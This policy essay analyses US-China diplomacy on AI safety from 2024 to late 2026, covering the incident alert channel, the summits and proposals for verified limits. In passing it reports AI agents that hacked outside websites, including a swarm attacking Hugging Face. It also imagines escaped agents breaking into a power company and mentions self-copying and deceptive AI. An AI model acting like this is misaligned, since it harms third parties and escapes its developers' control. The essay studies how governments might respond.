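The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. Better-matched delegations might not have prevented this, because Chinese officials may have wanted to talk about American chip controls whoever attended.

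In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. The two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. They needed very little trust because each already had its own reasons to keep the decision under human control.

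The governments then held no official AI dialogue until September 2026. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety within hours of returning to office in January 2025. In September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

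Unofficial talks continued throughout. Li, writing for China Focus, counts twelve rounds of the track II dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua. Private foundations pay for it, so neither government could end it by cutting a budget. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on five "red lines" in Beijing in March 2024, including one against AI that copies itself without human approval, and discussed deceptive AI in Shanghai in July 2025. Li nevertheless doubted that any official framework would follow while Trump was in office, a forecast that soon proved wrong.

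### Mythos and the Beijing summit

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that the company would not release the model to the public. Anthropic set up a programme to help other organizations protect themselves. The programme grew to 150 members in 15 countries, but none of the members were Chinese. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander consider the Mythos announcement the turning point in efforts to restart official talks.

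Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks later. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep such models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a government dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention non-state actors. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that the two governments' accounts of the whole summit differed in a similar way, with Washington publicizing deals and Beijing a doctrine.

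Relations over AI were not improving at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several American moves against China shortly before the meeting, including a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

Accidents that summer made the subject more urgent. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites. According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents attacked the best-known victim, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies then asked the US government to support international efforts to pace the automation of AI research.

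In late August, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, posted two conditions for talks, which observers took to be Beijing's. The two sides had to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and any rules had to bind American companies too. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States had already largely met the second condition. American models faced more restrictions at home than Chinese ones did, and in June the government's export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models for weeks.

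### The September agreement

On 20 September 2026, the United States and China held their first official AI talks since Geneva. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. Greer said that controls on chip exports were not up for discussion.

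China did not immediately accept the American proposal. Its account of the meeting listed AI alongside trade and investment but did not address the proposal. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry described the AI talks as the first held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, whose eighth round had just ended (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

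Xi visited Washington that week, and on 26 September both governments announced a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. Their statements differ slightly. The White House said the presidents had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and that the next exchange would be "by November" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The Chinese version kept the word AI and said the next round would be "in November" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)).

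It is unclear whether experts then met in November. The Korea Times took the American wording to mean the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, but the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described a dialogue specifically on AI. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks the next day mention a separate meeting of experts or an exchange of testing methods.

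### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

Bessent gave more detail on television the next day, in remarks that Reuters reported (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These commitments differ, because a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first but probably not the second.

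The Chinese account does not mention a military agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent said, but it is a general aim that Xi had already stated in July. The evidence for a military understanding therefore comes from the American account. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that, a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

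Like the 2024 nuclear statement, this understanding calls for something each government probably wants anyway, since few leaders would let a machine start a war. It would be harder to keep in a fast-moving battle, where the side that waits for human approval may lose. Neither country could easily check whether a person had approved a particular strike by the other.

### Did harmless cooperation come first?

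American and Chinese cooperation on everyday AI did not visibly lead to these talks. The ministers met in Chengdu in July 2026, two months after the presidents had agreed to a dialogue. Xi called for more cooperation in health and agriculture (China Daily, 2026), but at the same Beijing summit that launched the AI talks. The 1979 science agreement long predates the talks, but its latest renewal excludes AI.

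The four officials named at the New York meeting came from trade and finance, not from weather, health or farming. They had a working relationship and a schedule of meetings that AI could be added to. Cooperation did carry over to AI, but it came from trade talks rather than joint work on AI. This happened through contacts and an existing institution, and didn't require either side to think better of the other's intentions.

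The trade talks also started with easy subjects in a limited way, but too late to have helped bring about the AI dialogue or the incident channel. A new Board of Trade deals with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction. The presidents agreed to create it at the same summit as the AI dialogue, and it began work in the same week that they agreed on the incident channel.

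Officials gave their leaders most of the credit for the talks. In his November speech, Bessent said that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defined relations between the countries, and called their meetings "historic in their frequency" (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). As a member of Trump's cabinet, he has an obvious reason to say this, but each new step on AI was announced at or just after a summit, which supports his claim. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI. None of these officials or commentators credited joint work on low-risk applications. However, they were speaking publicly within weeks of the events, and internal records may eventually show otherwise.

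Fear of shared dangers explains the content of the talks better than the leaders' friendship does. Trump and Xi had also met in Busan in October 2025 and agreed on a trade truce, but the AI dialogue began only after Mythos, and the United States proposed incident alerts after the July hacks. Two cases can't prove that the incidents were decisive, but they fit the rival view that governments can start by discussing the danger itself.

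The United States kept its chip controls out of the talks, and neither government announced a trade concession in return for the incident channel. Trade may still have helped indirectly, because both governments wanted to preserve their trade truce and needed results to announce at summits.

It is harder to judge what the track II dialogues contributed. A text from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Brookings' partner, warns that one country could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, which an incident channel is meant to prevent. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), by two American participants, draws on seven years of these talks to discuss the prospects for official ones. But there is no public record of an idea or a participant moving from track II into the New York meeting. Li, who values the unofficial talks highly, says that their American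 participants work largely separately from the people who advise Congress on AI. The dialogue's glossary, for instance, has no route into the work of NIST, the American standards institute.

In 2024 the United States and China supported each other's UN resolutions on the benefits of AI, then went more than two years without official talks. In 2026 they agreed on an incident channel despite hardly any joint civilian work on AI, which is strong evidence that such work isn't necessary to agree on one. This doesn't show that joint work would be useless for a more demanding agreement, because the two countries haven't reached one.

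The new dialogue may also bring the two subjects together, since it covers benefits as well as risks. Neither government has said which benefits it means. If the benefits include weather or health, officials could make progress on those while talks on risks were stalled. They could also fill the agenda with the easier subject, as the later AI summits did.

### Talking while competing harder

The accusations grew sharper as the talks advanced. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China called the charge groundless. That week Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead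 of upcoming meeting*). Twelve days after the accusation, Bessent proposed the incident channel in New York.

The same thing happened before Shenzhen. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said these restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal would test the truce. Bessent argued that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

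Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai say the two countries have kept communicating, but their rivalry over chips, models and computing power has not eased. This is to be expected, since a hotline requires little trust because a government loses very little if its rival fails to use it.

The quarrels would matter much more for an agreement to limit training. Distillation accusations make Washington less confident that China would keep an agreement. Chip controls give Beijing a reason to suspect that American safety proposals are another way to hold China back, which may be why the CCTV post called for separating genuine threats from competition. Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that might restrict its ability to catch up, and most limits on frontier training would restrict it.

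### From a hotline to a verified limit

By early December 2026 the two countries had taken only the easiest steps.

| Step | What the governments had announced | How either side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A dialogue on risks and benefits | Attendance is visible |
| Warnings of serious incidents | A channel, but no public rules for using it | Only if an unreported incident came to light |
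| Human involvement in military decisions | An understanding, on the American account | Hardly at all from outside |
| Exchange of testing methods | An American expectation, but no result | By trying out the methods |
| A shared definition of a serious AI threat | Nothing | By comparing the two countries' rules with the agreed text |
| Limits on training frontier AI | Nothing | By monitoring chips and data centres |

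Even the hotline is incomplete. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. Nearly two months later, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

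Suppose an American company's experimental AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese electricity company. The Chinese government would see an attack coming from American computers. American officials could call quickly to explain that it was an accident, but they would say the same if they had ordered the attack. They would be more convincing if they also explained how to block the agents, because an attacker would not want to help stop its own attack. A channel for such calls would therefore work best if it connected engineers as well as diplomats, and if companies had to report incidents to it quickly.

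Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposal left out private companies. He considered it an achievable confidence-building measure but questioned whether the two countries would use it effectively. Their record gives some reason for doubt, since American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999.

### What should come next?

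Experts who follow the talks disagree about whether trust has to come first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that the substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told them that an alert system doesn't require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. Events so far support Sun's view, though Chen was also thinking of harder subjects such as AI weapons and distillation.

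Carnegie's Matt Sheehan would avoid the question by having each country improve AI safety for its own reasons, whatever the other does. He calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). The two countries would still share some methods that improve safety much more than capability. For example, he thinks a country should want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

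Sheehan expects these exchanges to show whether Chinese officials understand a risk and have put serious work into it, not whether China is honest. This distinction is sensible, because an official can easily lie about a government's intentions but would struggle to answer detailed questions about tests that nobody has run. Sheehan would not weaken chip controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety, because he thinks a reluctant concession would not produce real safety work. He accepts that parallel measures might not be enough. They would not let either country confirm that the other had stopped a dangerous training run.

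MacCarthy and Schonander want similar exchanges, also without negotiation, but hope regular contact between specialists will build trust. To avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks, they want each side to send both senior officials and technical experts. They would also keep chip controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open models off the agenda. Leaving these out might keep the meetings going, but it would postpone the disputes that make limits hard to agree on.

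The Center for American Progress wants to move faster. Before the September talks, it proposed five results, including the incident channel. The other four were a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on slowing frontier development, a commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control, and a joint statement by the presidents about losing control of AI. The governments have announced none of these four as proposed, although their dialogue could eventually take up the first two. Publishing research requires the least trust, because the United States would benefit from Chinese developers using American safety methods even if China published nothing in return.

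Li proposes building on research ties. He suggests that participants in the track II dialogues work with standards bodies in both countries, and that governments recruit from these dialogues when they hire AI officials. He also suggests that the two countries jointly help poorer ones learn to govern AI, which would give the United States and China a stake in maintaining the research network. This last proposal is the closest to starting with low-risk cooperation, but it would still concern AI governance rather than applications such as farming or weather forecasting.

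MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, as wanting the talks to produce safety agreements that would restrict China's AI development somewhat and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He would also tighten export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible. He agrees that the safety talks should not cover those controls, but Beijing may not see the two as separate. A Chinese official would have to explain at home why China should accept limits from a rival that was also trying to stay ahead.

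Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Unresolved issues for that meeting include the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.
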